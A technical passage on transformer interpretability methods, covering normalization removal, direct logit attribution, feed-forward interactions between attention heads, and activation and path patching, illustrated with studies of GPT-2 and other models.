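The preprint concluded that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". The conference version, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, concludes only that these models can perform comparably without it after training. The findings on confidence neurons are more consistent with this narrower claim.

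Later work has made removal simpler but has not extended it to larger models. In *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026) use a single gate to fade out all the normalizations at once, again on GPT-2 models up to XL. Without normalization, their GPT-2 XL had a loss of 2.53 on the fine-tuning data, compared with 2.51 for Baroni and colleagues' version and 2.48 for the control. On the unfiltered Pile, its loss was 2.65, compared with 130 for Baroni and colleagues' version.

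Kanavalau and colleagues also found why the final normalization is the hardest to remove. Once the model gives the right token the highest logit, training can lower the loss further by lengthening the final vector, which scales up all the logits together. The final normalization prevents this by making the vector's length irrelevant. Without it, they need a penalty that keeps the length near a fixed target. Their most stable models keep the final normalization, so they still have the division that makes direct logit attribution inexact.

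In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) removed all 25 normalizations from a model the size of GPT-2 small with modified attention and feed-forward layers. This increased the loss by 0.0087. Somani wanted to prove properties of circuits with an automatic solver, which is easier without the division in normalization.

Models can also be trained without normalization from the start. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) reports that simple functions applied to each dimension separately can outperform normalization layers. As Kanavalau and colleagues note, these functions are still nonlinear, so they don't make contributions exact. They also shrink each dimension by a different factor, so the heads don't share a common divisor. For models above 1.5 billion parameters, freezing the scale remains the practical choice.

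### Whether frozen scale ranks heads correctly

Researchers often care more about which heads contribute most than about the size of each contribution. Frozen scale can still rank the heads correctly if the same divisor applies to all of them, because an error in the divisor changes every contribution by the same factor and preserves their order. This holds when we compare heads' contributions to one logit, at one position, in one run. We could even leave S out, but we have to keep the gain because it differs across dimensions and can favour one head over another.

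Accounting for the divisors can change the ranking of heads when we combine positions or prompts. Suppose head A writes 4 units towards the right token on a prompt where the divisor is 10 and nothing on a prompt where it is 2, while head B writes nothing on the first prompt and 2 units on the second. A averages 2 and B averages 1 before division, but the averages become 0.2 and 0.5 after it. Differences of this size occur between positions. In GPT-2 medium, the vector at the first token is close to ten times as long as the others for much of the network, so the same write there counts for about a tenth as much.

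The ranking of heads can also change when different components read their outputs. Each layer normalizes the stream it receives, and the stream tends to grow from layer to layer, so an output of fixed size makes up a smaller share of what later layers read. The layers also have different gains. A ranking of heads by their effect on a component in layer 5 is therefore not directly comparable to a ranking by their effect on one in layer 30.

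A third problem arises even at a single position if the ranking is meant to predict the effect of removing each head, because removing different heads changes the divisor by different amounts. Suppose the logit is 10. Removing a head that contributes 0.5 and has a ratio S/S′ of 1.02 lowers the logit by 0.31, while removing one that contributes 0.4 and doesn't affect the divisor lowers it by 0.40, so direct logit attribution ranks the two heads in the wrong order. Rushing and Nanda found that heads do differ in this way. For one head in the last layer of GPT-2 small, zero ablation changed the divisor far more than the other two ablations did, while for another head in that layer all three had similar effects.

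Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) rely on the ranking defence in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, a study of six current models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and OLMo-3.1 families. They looked for heads that find a relevant sentence in a long text when the answer does not appear there word for word. To score a head, they take the dot product of its output from the relevant sentence with the answer token's unembedding row, then subtract the same dot product for an equal length of the remaining text. The formula omits the final divisor and the gain.

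Leaving out the divisor doesn't change the order of the heads for a single answer token. But the final score averages over many answer tokens and texts without rescaling, so tokens with a long final vector count for more. Leaving out the gain could change the order even for a single token.

Ablation supports the selection as a whole. Removing the 50 highest-scoring heads of Qwen3-8B lowered the overlap between its answers and the correct ones from 0.401 to 0.000. Removing 50 heads chosen by an earlier method, based on where heads attend, lowered it to 0.292, and removing random heads had little effect. The evidence for the order within the selection is much weaker. When Gema and colleagues ranked heads by activation patching instead, the two rankings shared only two of their top ten heads in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. Normalization can't explain all of this disagreement, because patching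 also counts effects that pass through later components. Gema and colleagues recommend treating the top heads as a group that works together rather than as individually important heads.

### Normalizing a layer's output

Some models, such as OLMo 2, normalize a layer's output before adding it to the stream. *NormFormer* (2021), an early example of this design, added a LayerNorm after the attention layer and a learned scale for each head. The scale is constant, so it can be folded into the head's output matrix, but the LayerNorm contains another division. According to *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026), OLMo 3, like OLMo 2, normalizes only the outputs of its attention and feed-forward layers, while Gemma 2 normalizes both inputs and outputs.

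If h_1, h_2 and so on are the outputs of the heads in one layer, and g is the learned gain, the layer now writes

g (h_1 + h_2 + …)/R, with R = RMS(h_1 + h_2 + …)

Freezing R as well as S gives each head a contribution of u · (g h)/(R S), where the gain multiplies h dimension by dimension. These contributions still add up correctly for that run, but removing one head now changes what the other heads in its layer write. For example, if the stream has two dimensions, the gain is 1, and two heads output (3, 0) and (0, 4), then R is 3.54 and the layer writes (0.85, 1.13). Removing the first head lowers R to 2.83, and the layer writes (0, 1.41). The second head now writes a quarter more, although its own output is unchanged.

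A layer that normalizes the combined output of its heads produces a vector of the same length before the gain is applied, however many heads are active. Removing a head therefore never just shrinks the layer's output, because normalization rescales the combined output of the remaining heads to that length. A head that does little on a given input can also appear important when the others are removed, because normalization scales its small output up to the full length.

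The ranking defence also becomes weaker, because heads share R only within a layer. Multiplying raw head outputs by the unembedding matrix can therefore rank heads from different layers in the wrong order, even at a single position and with the right final divisor. Any such score for an OLMo 3 model has to include the R of the head's layer.

Models that normalize only outputs have a partly offsetting advantage. They divide the output of each attention or feed-forward layer rather than its input, so a head's values are a linear function of everything that earlier components added to the stream.

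### Normalizing queries and keys

Many recent models also normalize the queries and keys inside each attention head, a technique that goes back to *Query-Key Normalization for Transformers* (2020). Tao, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization*, name OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 among the models that use it. Its purpose is to stop attention scores from growing so large during training that learning becomes unstable. Each query becomes

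q̂ = g q/√(‖q‖²/d_head + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and the keys get the same treatment with their own gain. The values stay as they are. Once we have recorded the attention pattern, a head's output is therefore still the same weighted sum of values, and direct logit attribution works as before. What changes is the explanation of the pattern.

Without this normalization, the score between two positions is the length of the query times the length of the key times the cosine of the angle between them. A longer query makes the attention pattern sharper, and a longer key increases the magnitude of that token's scores with every query, so an earlier head can influence attention just by lengthening a vector. Normalization removes this possibility almost entirely, leaving an earlier head to affect where a later one attends by changing the direction of its queries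 or keys. Tao and colleagues tested this in models with 190 million parameters by swapping key lengths between tokens while keeping the keys' directions. The loss rose by 0.188 in the standard model and by 0.00012 in the model with normalized queries and keys.

The expansion of the attention score into Q-composition, K-composition and the other terms also needs a correction, because each term is now divided by the lengths of the query and the key. If both lengths are frozen, the terms still add up to the recorded score. But removing the previous-token head from an induction circuit, for example, would change the length of the key at "ley" and so rescale even the terms that don't involve that head. However, if the model applies RMSNorm to the stream before computing the queries, the second normalization cancels the factor by which the first shrinks the query (apart from the effect of ε). The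 size of the stream then no longer affects where a head attends, though it still affects what the head moves.

Models differ in how they compute the divisor. *Text Capability Loss in Vision-Language Adaptation* (2026) distinguishes a version in which each head has its own divisor from a layerwise version, in which all the heads of a layer share one. In the layerwise version, a head with a short query gets smaller attention scores than its neighbours. If a layer has two heads with queries of equal length and the first head's query doubles in length, the shared divisor rises by a factor of 1.58 and the second head's scores fall by 37%, which flattens its attention pattern. This happens even though the heads run in parallel and the second does not read the first's output. Path expansion cannot represent this influence because it treats the heads of a layer as independent.

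## What feed-forward layers do to a head's contribution

If we hold the attention patterns and the normalization divisors at their recorded values, a head's output is a separate term in the input to a feed-forward neuron. Elhage and colleagues note that this input is a sum over the token embedding and the heads, just as the logits are in an attention-only model. In a deeper model, the sum also includes the outputs of earlier feed-forward layers. The neuron then applies its nonlinear function to the whole sum, so its output no longer has a separate term for each head.

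### Two neurons, two heads

Suppose heads A and B add a and b to a neuron's input, where each value is 1 when the head is present and 0 when it is removed. An AND neuron computes ReLU(a + b − 1), which is positive only if both heads are present. An OR neuron computes −ReLU(1 − a − b), where the leading minus sign is a negative output weight. Either head is enough to raise its output from −1 to 0.

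| Heads present | AND neuron | OR neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −1 |
| A only | 0 | 0 |
| B only | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 0 |

In both neurons, the two heads together raise the output by 1. There are several ways to divide that 1 between them.

If we remove only head A, the AND neuron falls from 1 to 0, so A gets a credit of 1. Removing only B gives B the same credit. The OR neuron stays at 1 whichever head we remove, so neither head gets credit for it.

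The *gradient* method computes a head's credit by multiplying what the head wrote by the slope of the neuron's output at the actual input. The AND neuron is on and has a slope of 1, so each head gets a credit of 1. The ReLU in the OR neuron is off, so the slope and both credits are 0.

Suppose we fix each neuron's on/off state at its recorded value. The AND neuron is on, so it computes a + b − 1. Each head gets 1 and the bias gets −1, which add up to the output. The OR neuron is off, so its output is 0 whatever the heads write, and each head gets 0.

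A head's Shapley value is the amount it raises the output when we add the heads one at a time, averaged over all possible orders. The output rises by 1 when we add the second head in the AND neuron, or the first head in the OR neuron. Each head is first in one order and second in the other, so its Shapley value is 1/2 in both neurons.

| Method | AND: credit per head | AND: both heads | OR: credit per head | OR: both heads |
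|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one head | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed on/off state | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

The first three methods agree only because removing one head happens to bring these neurons exactly to their thresholds. If the AND neuron's bias is −1.5 instead, its output is 0.5. Removing a head then gives a credit of 0.5, the gradient and the fixed state still give 1, and the Shapley value gives 0.25. The gradient and the fixed state also differ in models that use GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU that multiplies its input by a number between 0 and 1. Holding that number fixed in the original AND neuron gives each head 0.84, while the gradient gives 1.08.

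The disagreement comes from a quantity called the interaction. If f(a, b) is the neuron's output, the interaction is

f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0)

The interaction between the two heads would be zero if their effects simply added up. It is +1 for the AND neuron and −1 for the OR neuron. Measuring a head's contribution by removing it credits the head with its effect alone plus the whole interaction, while the Shapley value credits it with its effect alone plus half the interaction. The model's computation gives no reason to prefer one division over another.

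Virtual attention heads raised a similar problem, but their joint term was a separate product that one could report by itself. A neuron's interaction also depends on everything else that writes to its input. If a third component adds 1 to the AND neuron's input, the neuron computes ReLU(a + b). For these heads that is a plain sum, so the interaction disappears and all four methods give each head 1, even though the heads and their weights have not changed.

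### Shapley credit and its limits

The Shapley value comes from the theory of cooperative games. *Shapley Head Pruning* (2022) applies it to attention heads by giving each head a gate that is either open or closed. If v(S) is the model's performance with only the heads in S switched on, minus its performance with none, then a head's credit is

φ_h = average over orders of [v(S ∪ {h}) − v(S)]

where S is the set of heads that come before h in the order. The credits always add up to the total change, and heads that are interchangeable get equal credit. Removing one head at a time doesn't have the first of these properties. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) proved in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* that leave-one-out values cannot be Shapley values except in a degenerate case, so the mismatch isn't peculiar to the two neurons above.

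An exact calculation is infeasible for a whole model. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and therefore about 2 × 10^43 combinations of open and closed gates, so researchers have to sample them. Most of these combinations put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use. The result also depends on whether closing a gate sets the head's output to zero, an average or something else.

Even an exact Shapley value does not distinguish the AND neuron from the OR neuron. It gives each head 1/2 in both, although removing A disables the AND neuron and does nothing to the OR neuron. Somebody who wanted to switch off a behaviour would need to know which kind of neuron was involved.

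*How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) uses another method whose credits add up, as Shapley values do. To handle saturated units, whose gradient is zero although their input matters, as in the OR neuron, it averages the gradient over all the points between a baseline and the actual input. For the two neurons above, this also gives 1/2 to each head. But if A writes 2 into the AND neuron and B writes 1, the output is 2, and the Shapley credits are 1.5 and 0.5, while the averaged gradient gives 1.33 and 0.67.

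Measuring the effects of both removing and restoring a head is more informative than looking for a single fair number. If we start with both heads missing and restore only A, the AND neuron doesn't change and the OR neuron rises by 1, the reverse of what happens when we remove A. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, used this contrast to sort the connections between components of GPT-2 small. They labelled a connection AND if only removal detected it, OR if only restoration did, and ADDER if both did.

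They then checked the labels on the Mary-and-John task. Cutting two AND connections into the same component did about as much damage as cutting one. Cutting a single OR connection did little, and cutting two ADDER connections did much more damage than cutting one. The OR connections came almost entirely from components with the same function, while the AND connections usually came from components with different functions. ADDER connections contributed the most to the output, which gives some support to adding up contributions. However, the number of connections of each type varied with the search method, and the labels depend on the two searches having comparable cut-offs. Even with comparable cut-offs, some neurons would fall between AND and ADDER. With a bias of −0.5, for example, restoring one head raises the output by 0.5, while removing one lowers it by 1.

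### Heads that work through feed-forward layers

The best-documented example of attention heads supplying input to later feed-forward layers comes from *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023), which studies GPT-2 small. Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the model should prefer two-digit endings above 32. On 10,000 such sentences, the model gave valid endings a total probability that was on average 81.7 percentage points higher than that of invalid ones.

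Hanna and colleagues changed the start year to one ending in 01 and fed the resulting activations into chosen connections only. Feed-forward layers 8 to 11 (counting from zero) and head 1 of attention layer 9 had the largest direct effect on the answer. A feed-forward layer at the last position has no access to the start year's token "32", but seven attention heads in layers 5 to 9 attend to that token and bring it to the last position. Feed-forward layer 8 relies on six of these heads, and feed-forward layer 9 relies on the seventh, head 1 of layer 9.

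The heads have some direct effect on the answer, but their main role is to supply the start year, 32, for later layers to compare against. Feed-forward layers 9 and 10 raise the years above 32. When Hanna and colleagues multiplied the heads' outputs by the unembedding matrix, the token that the heads raised most was "32" itself. Read as a direct logit attribution, this result would suggest that the heads promote a wrong answer.

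Feed-forward layers also pass information to one another. Changing what layer 8 sends directly to the logits lowered performance by 14%, while changing what it sends through later feed-forward layers lowered it by 39%. For layer 10, the drops were 56% and 16%. A head that feeds into layer 8 therefore acts through a chain of nonlinear layers.

No single neuron in layer 10 could do the comparison, because a neuron can only scale one fixed pattern of changes to the logits. The ten most important of the layer's 3,072 neurons together produced a rough version of "greater than". Dividing credit among the heads would therefore require accounting for interactions in many neurons at once. This is one motive for replacing the layer with a more interpretable substitute, as *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) does for this task.

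What the feed-forward layers read is also less clear than it seems. When Hanna and colleagues removed all linearly readable information about the start year from the heads' outputs, the probability difference fell only from 81.7 to 64.7 points.

Factual recall is a real counterpart of the AND neuron. Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied how Pythia 2.8B names an athlete's sport. For most athletes, the last token of the surname isn't enough to determine the sport. Heads in the first two layers bring the other parts of the name to that token, and feed-forward layers 2 to 6 look up the sport from the combination. Accuracy fell only slightly when the team replaced the output of all attention layers from layer 2 onwards with averages during the lookup. Later heads, notably head 20 of layer 16, carry the sport to the end of the prompt.

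Direct logit attribution at the last position would credit those later heads with the answer. The early heads write at the athlete's name, so they have no direct effect on the answer, even though the lookup depends on their output. The lookup also depends on the surname's embedding, which is already at that position, so a head's output interacts with a token's own embedding as well as with the outputs of other heads.

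In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) looked for such links neuron by neuron. They selected neurons in the last layers of GPT-2 and Pythia models whose output strongly favours one token, such as "as". For each head, they took the dot product of its output with the neuron's input weights, which is the part of the calculation that remains linear. Some heads drove a neuron only in certain contexts. One drove the "as" neuron in "as early as" and "as high as" but not in "such as".

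The score measures what a head adds to the neuron's input, not how much the neuron's output depends on the head. Neo and colleagues therefore also set individual heads to zero. This reduced the probability of the neuron's token more on prompts where the head was active than on other prompts, and the difference was highly statistically significant in all three GPT-2 sizes they tested. But the reductions were small, and Neo and colleagues suggest that other heads may have the same effect in the same contexts or compensate when one is removed. The neurons were also close to their maximum activation on these prompts, where losing one of several inputs may matter less.

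In *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024) tried to summarize the whole effect of a feed-forward layer on the heads before it. Using prompts that asked GPT-2 small for capital cities, they fitted the layer's output as a weighted sum of the outputs of the heads in the same layer, the incoming stream and a constant vector. In layer 9, the weight was 0.08 for head 8, which brings the country's name to the last position, and −0.64 for head 11, as if the feed-forward layer had erased almost two thirds of head 11's output.

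These weights describe the layer's average behaviour over 225 similar prompts. They summarize which outputs the layer tends to strengthen or cancel, but a regression cannot show what the layer would do if a head were missing. In the AND neuron, for instance, the effect of A depends on whether B is present, so no single weight for A can describe it.

Interactions of both kinds also occur in a larger model. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, studied how Llama 2-7B reassembles a word split into two tokens, such as "po" and "or". They paired splits that the model reassembles well with splits it reassembles badly, and moved activations from the good case to the bad one. They measured success by how closely the vector in a late layer resembled the one for the unsplit word. Moving the output of head 27 in layer 1 closed 17% of the gap, and moving the outputs of heads 24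 and 28 together closed 7%. Moving all three closed 39%, more than the 24% expected if the effects added up.

That excess is what AND neurons would produce, and the feed-forward layer that follows does combine the heads' signal with the last token. When the two splits shared their first token and differed in the second, moving this layer's output closed 53% of the gap, while moving the attention output closed only 1%. However, many more layers lie between these heads and the point of measurement, and the similarity measure is nonlinear, so these figures aren't enough to attribute the interaction to particular neurons. In longer words, the middle tokens pass information along, and there the pattern was closer to OR. Corrupting all the middle positions of a five-token word together did 1.6 times the summed damage of corrupting each one alone.

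### Erasure in GELU-4L

Later components can also remove what a head wrote. Elhage and colleagues suspected this in 2021, because the neurons and heads writing to the stream far outnumber its dimensions. They had seen neurons whose output weights point almost opposite to their input weights, and heads that seemed to copy the negative of the current token. They called this possible function "memory management".

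Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) documented a clear case in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*. Their model, GELU-4L, has four layers, with feed-forward layers and LayerNorm, and a stream of 512 dimensions. To track how much of a head's output b remains in a later vector a, they defined the projection ratio

PR(a, b) = a · b / ‖b‖²

A ratio of 1 means that a contains all of b, and 0 means that nothing remains along b's direction. If a is another component's output, a negative ratio means that the component writes against b. For example, if b = (2, 0), a component that writes (−1.8, 0.5) has a ratio of −0.9 and cancels 90% of b.

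On 300 samples of the training data, the ratio for the output of head 2 in layer 0 stayed at about 1 until the end of layer 1, then dropped to 0.12 after the attention heads in layer 2 added their outputs. Six of the eight heads in layer 2 helped erase the early head's output, together removing a median of 90.7% of it.

The six heads might have been writing in that direction for unrelated reasons. To test this, Janiak and colleagues subtracted the early head's output from the six heads' value inputs and changed nothing else. The ratio after layer 2 rose from 0.12 to 0.91, so most of the erasure was a response to the early head's output.

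Direct logit attribution treats the early head and the later heads that erase its output as separate contributors. Janiak and colleagues measured how much each contributed to the difference in logits between the model's two most likely tokens. For the later heads, they counted only the part of the output that depended on the early head. The two contributions were strongly anti-correlated (r = −0.70), and on average the later heads cancelled about 61% of the early head's apparent contribution.

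They then built prompts to exploit this. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model correctly predicts "bottom", and direct logit attribution credits the early head with a substantial share of the lead of "bottom" over "top". But when they replaced the head's input with unrelated text, its apparent contribution hardly changed across 300 random texts. The head happens to write in a direction that favours "bottom" regardless of the prompt. Other heads with high scores on the same prompts lost much of their apparent contribution under this test, as expected of heads that use the prompt.

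Direct logit attribution measures the early head's direct effect correctly here, but it is a mistake to read that number as the head's contribution to the prediction. The erasure in GELU-4L runs through the values of attention heads, so in an attention-only model the path expansion would show it as virtual heads that cancel the direct term. The feed-forward layers make the head's remaining influence hard to trace, because those in layers 0 and 1 read its output before the erasure, and whatever they compute from it counts as their own contribution.

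The study covers one head in one small model. Feed-forward layers can also erase, as McGrath and colleagues reported for Chinchilla 7B. Janiak and colleagues recommend testing across prompts with different correct answers, so that a constant push towards one token averages out. They also recommend adding activation patching to measure indirect effects.

### Circuits that run from head to head

However, some behaviours may hardly use the feed-forward layers, in which case the exact account would nearly hold for them. Induction heads in large models may be one example, and the Mary-and-John circuit looks like another. In this circuit, some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice, others pass this on, and the heads that copy names then attend to "Mary". *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) shows that a two-layer model with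 no feed-forward layers can learn the task.

Work on how heads communicate provides further support. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) found that, in a suitable basis, the outputs of a few earlier heads are generally sufficient to explain a later head's output, even though nearly every earlier head writes something into the directions that the later head reads. Even in factual recall, the last step may be close to a sum. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) identifies four mechanisms, including three kinds of attention head, that each add to the right answer.

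This is a good argument about particular behaviours, but a circuit diagram made of heads doesn't establish it. Wang and colleagues did not intervene on feed-forward layers when they searched for the Mary-and-John circuit, so a connection between two heads in their diagram may pass through a feed-forward layer. In preliminary tests, GPT-2 small still did the task well when they removed any single feed-forward layer except the first, but failed when they removed all eleven later layers together. Those layers might substitute for one another, like the heads in the OR neuron. Or they might do nothing specific to the task, and removing them all might damage the model too much for it to work.

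A high score for a set of heads also doesn't show that those heads do the task almost alone. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) evaluated eight heads from the greater-than circuit with every feed-forward layer left intact. They scored 0.768, close to the full model's performance, and the circuit still scored 0.727 with most feed-forward layers ablated. But the ablated version keeps the few feed-forward layers that, according to Hanna and colleagues, carry out the comparison.

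A better test would separate what the feed-forward layers transmit from the general support they give. For the Mary-and-John task, one could replace an early head's output with its output on a sentence with other names, then recompute the later heads while holding every later feed-forward layer at its original output. If the logit difference changes as much as it does when those layers are recomputed too, the head's influence probably doesn't run through them. Comparing the results prompt by prompt would reveal opposite effects that could cancel in the average.

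The reverse test is also needed, because removal can miss components that substitute for each other. This test starts from the sentence with other names, holds the feed-forward layers at their outputs for that sentence, and restores only the heads in the circuit. If the preference for "Mary" returns, the heads can produce it without any name-specific information from the feed-forward layers. Both tests should hold all the feed-forward layers at once, because holding them one at a time would repeat the ambiguity in Wang and colleagues' results.

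The first feed-forward layer may deserve an exception. In Pythia, it reads the stream before any head has written to it, so its output depends only on the current token. Google DeepMind's team therefore treats it as a second embedding, and a head-to-head account can include it and remain exact. In GPT-2, the first layer's heads write to the stream before the feed-forward layer reads it, so treating that layer as an embedding is only an approximation.

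## Patching a head's output and patching one connection

It is hard to calculate how a nonlinear layer's output divides among the heads before it, but easy to change one head and run the rest of the model again. Activation patching does this by inserting the head's output from one prompt into a run on a matched prompt. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, the output comes from a clean prompt and goes into a run on a corrupted version of it. The score is the share of the gap in logit difference between the two prompts that the patch closes:

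patching effect = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

Here LD is the logit difference. If it is 3.5 on the clean prompt, −3.5 on the corrupted prompt and −2.1 after patching, the effect is 1.4/7 = 0.2. Later heads, feed-forward layers and normalizations all respond to the patch, so the score measures the head's total effect without freezing the normalization scale. But the score applies only to the particular change the experimenter chose to make.

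### The heads in the indirect object identification circuit

Wang and colleagues call the Mary-and-John task indirect object identification (IOI), because "Mary" is the indirect object of "gave". One way to solve it is to find all the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the other. Wang and colleagues found 26 heads in GPT-2 small that together do roughly this. The table uses the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

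| Heads | Number | Write at | Attend mainly to | Act on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | "went" | first "John" | keys of the induction heads |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | second "John" | first "John" | values of the S-inhibition heads |
| Induction | 4 | second "John" | "went" | values of the S-inhibition heads |
| S-inhibition | 4 | final "to" | second "John" | queries of the name movers |
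| Name mover | 3 | final "to" | "Mary" | logits, in favour of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 2 | final "to" | "Mary" | logits, against "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 8 | final "to" | varies | logits, mainly when the name movers are missing |

The S-inhibition heads reduce the name movers' attention to the subject (S), "John", which leaves "Mary". The induction heads are unusual here because they signal that a name has occurred before instead of predicting the next token. One duplicate-token head and two induction heads have blurrier attention patterns than the rest and act on the S-inhibition heads' keys.

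### Choosing the matched prompt

Wang and colleagues patched the outputs of the four S-inhibition heads from several prompts into the original run. The logit difference, "Mary" minus "John", depended heavily on which prompt the outputs came from.

| Prompt that supplied the four heads' outputs | What differs from the original | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … John | nothing | 3.55 |
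| John and Mary … Mary | which name repeats | 1.77 |
| John and Mary … John | where the repeated name first occurs | −0.99 |
| Mary and John … Mary | both | −3.16 |

The heads evidently carry two signals, one for the identity of the repeated name and one for its earlier position, and the name movers respond more to the position. A sum of two separate effects reproduces the results with an average error of 7% of the original logit difference. Using only the second prompt would have made these heads seem much less important than using the fourth.

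The choice of corrupted prompt also affects which heads are detected. Zhang and Nanda patched every head separately, counting a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. When the corrupted prompt replaced the second "John" with "Mary", they detected three of the four S-inhibition heads but only one of the three name movers. When the corrupted prompt replaced the first "John" and "Mary" with random names, they detected all three name movers, both negative name movers and no S-inhibition heads.

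The second result makes sense because "Mary" no longer appears in the corrupted prompt. Restoring an S-inhibition head can redirect the name movers' attention, but it can't supply the missing name. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend making narrow changes to the prompt when exploring, to learn what each component tracks, and varying everything the circuit should respond to when confirming a finished circuit.

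Some earlier work corrupted the prompt by adding random noise to a token's embedding, which can damage the mechanism under study. On clean prompts, the name movers gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.58. With noise on the second "John", they gave 0.26 to "Mary" and 0.21 to the first "John". Restoring the values of the S-inhibition heads closed the whole gap in logit difference when the corruption was a name swap, but only 49% of it when the corruption was noise. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend swapping tokens where possible.

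### Choosing the metric

Measuring a patch's effect by probability can miss heads that work against the right answer. In Zhang and Nanda's runs with the second "John" replaced, the probability of "Mary" was only 0.03 on average, so no patch could lower it by more than that. They counted a head as negative if patching it lowered the probability by about 0.027. Patching head 10 of layer 11, one of the negative name movers, lowered it by 0.022, so the head went undetected. With three unrelated names in the corrupted prompt, the probability of "Mary" was 0.0005, and they detected neither negative head. The logit difference has no such lower limit, and they detected both heads with it in both experiments.

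Accuracy can also mislead when several heads each contribute a little, because the one that happens to push the right answer into first place gets all the credit. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference for exploration but advise computing several metrics, since this takes little extra computation once the model has run. The KL divergence, an alternative, compares the model's whole output distribution before and after the patch. It picks up the effects of both harmful and helpful heads, but also picks up changes unrelated to the task.

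### Restoring or corrupting

The procedure above puts a clean value into a corrupted run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call *denoising*. The reverse, *noising*, puts a corrupted value into a clean run. Denoising tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. The two tests can give different results, as removing and restoring a head did for the AND and OR neurons.

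Heimersheim and Nanda describe a toy circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A previous-token head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, noising identifies the head, the neuron and both embeddings, while denoising identifies only the neuron. Restoring the neuron brings back the answer because its saved output already reflects what the head copied, so earlier components may still be involved when denoising a later one succeeds.

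Measuring the effect in both directions gives stronger evidence. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026) does this for models such as Qwen3-8B working through logic problems step by step. At the points where the model chooses a premise or a rule, patching about 3% of all heads restored most of the clean behaviour in the corrupted run, and corrupting those heads in the clean run removed most of it. The heads that read the facts and rules from the prompt were in earlier layers, and their effects were more spread out.

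However, patching only one component at a time misses some interactions, even if we patch in both directions. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) calculates how much it misses in an idealized case. Suppose x and y are the changes to two components, and the output is a polynomial in x and y of degree three or less. The polynomial has ten possible terms, and three of them (xy, x²y and xy²) are zero unless both components change. Patching one component at a time therefore can't detect 30% of the terms. With five components, the figure is 71.4%.

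These figures assume affine connections, meaning linear ones plus a constant. The paper reports that single-component patching always detected some trace of the missing terms in the class of functions it tested, so it may do the same in real connections. Zhang and Nanda saw joint effects of this kind in GPT-2 XL's recall of facts. Patching several neighbouring feed-forward layers together gave a peak effect 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the effects of patching each layer alone.

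### Path patching

Activation patching can show that the S-inhibition heads matter, but not that they work through the name movers' queries. In general, it can't distinguish a head A that acts on the output only through B from a head A that acts on the output itself while B amplifies the result. Path patching separates these cases by letting the change reach only a chosen receiver. Wang and colleagues' version has four runs. In this example, the sender is an S-inhibition head and the receivers are the name movers' queries:

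1. Run the model on a sentence with three unrelated names and save the sender's output.
2. Run it on the original sentence and save the output of every head.
3. Run it on the original sentence again with the sender's output from the first run and every other head frozen at its output from the second. Save the queries that the name movers would compute from the resulting stream.
4. Run it on the original sentence once more, replacing only the name movers' queries with the saved ones and recomputing everything after them.

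The connection's effect is the change in logit difference between the second and fourth runs, averaged over at least 200 sentence pairs. If the receiver is the final residual stream, the same procedure measures the head's effect on the logits, excluding any effect that passes through other heads.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They patched the paths from each head to the logits and identified the three name movers, which lowered the logit difference when patched, and the two negative name movers, which raised it. Patching paths to the name movers' queries identified the four S-inhibition heads. Patching all four together made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". Wang and colleagues then traced the S-inhibition heads' values to heads at the second "John", and the induction heads' keys to two previous-token heads.

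The researchers tested each connection by experiment, but they relied partly on reasoning to choose which of a head's inputs to trace. For example, they did not trace the name movers' values, because these heads seem to copy whatever name they attend to. When the researchers applied the heads' output-value matrices to name tokens, the same name was among the top five logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

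### Recomputing or holding the layers in between

In the third run, Wang and colleagues froze the other heads but recomputed the feed-forward layers and the normalizations. This is why a "direct" connection in their diagram can run through feed-forward layers. Let x be the stream that head B reads in the original run, S its normalization divisor, and Δa the change in head A's output. Let W be B's query, key or value matrix, with the constant parts of normalization folded in. If we hold everything between the heads fixed, including the divisor, B's query, key or value changes by

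W Δa / S

If we recompute the feed-forward layers and the divisor, it changes by

W (x + Δa + Δm)/S′ − W x/S

where Δm is the total change in the outputs of the feed-forward layers between the heads and S′ is the new divisor.

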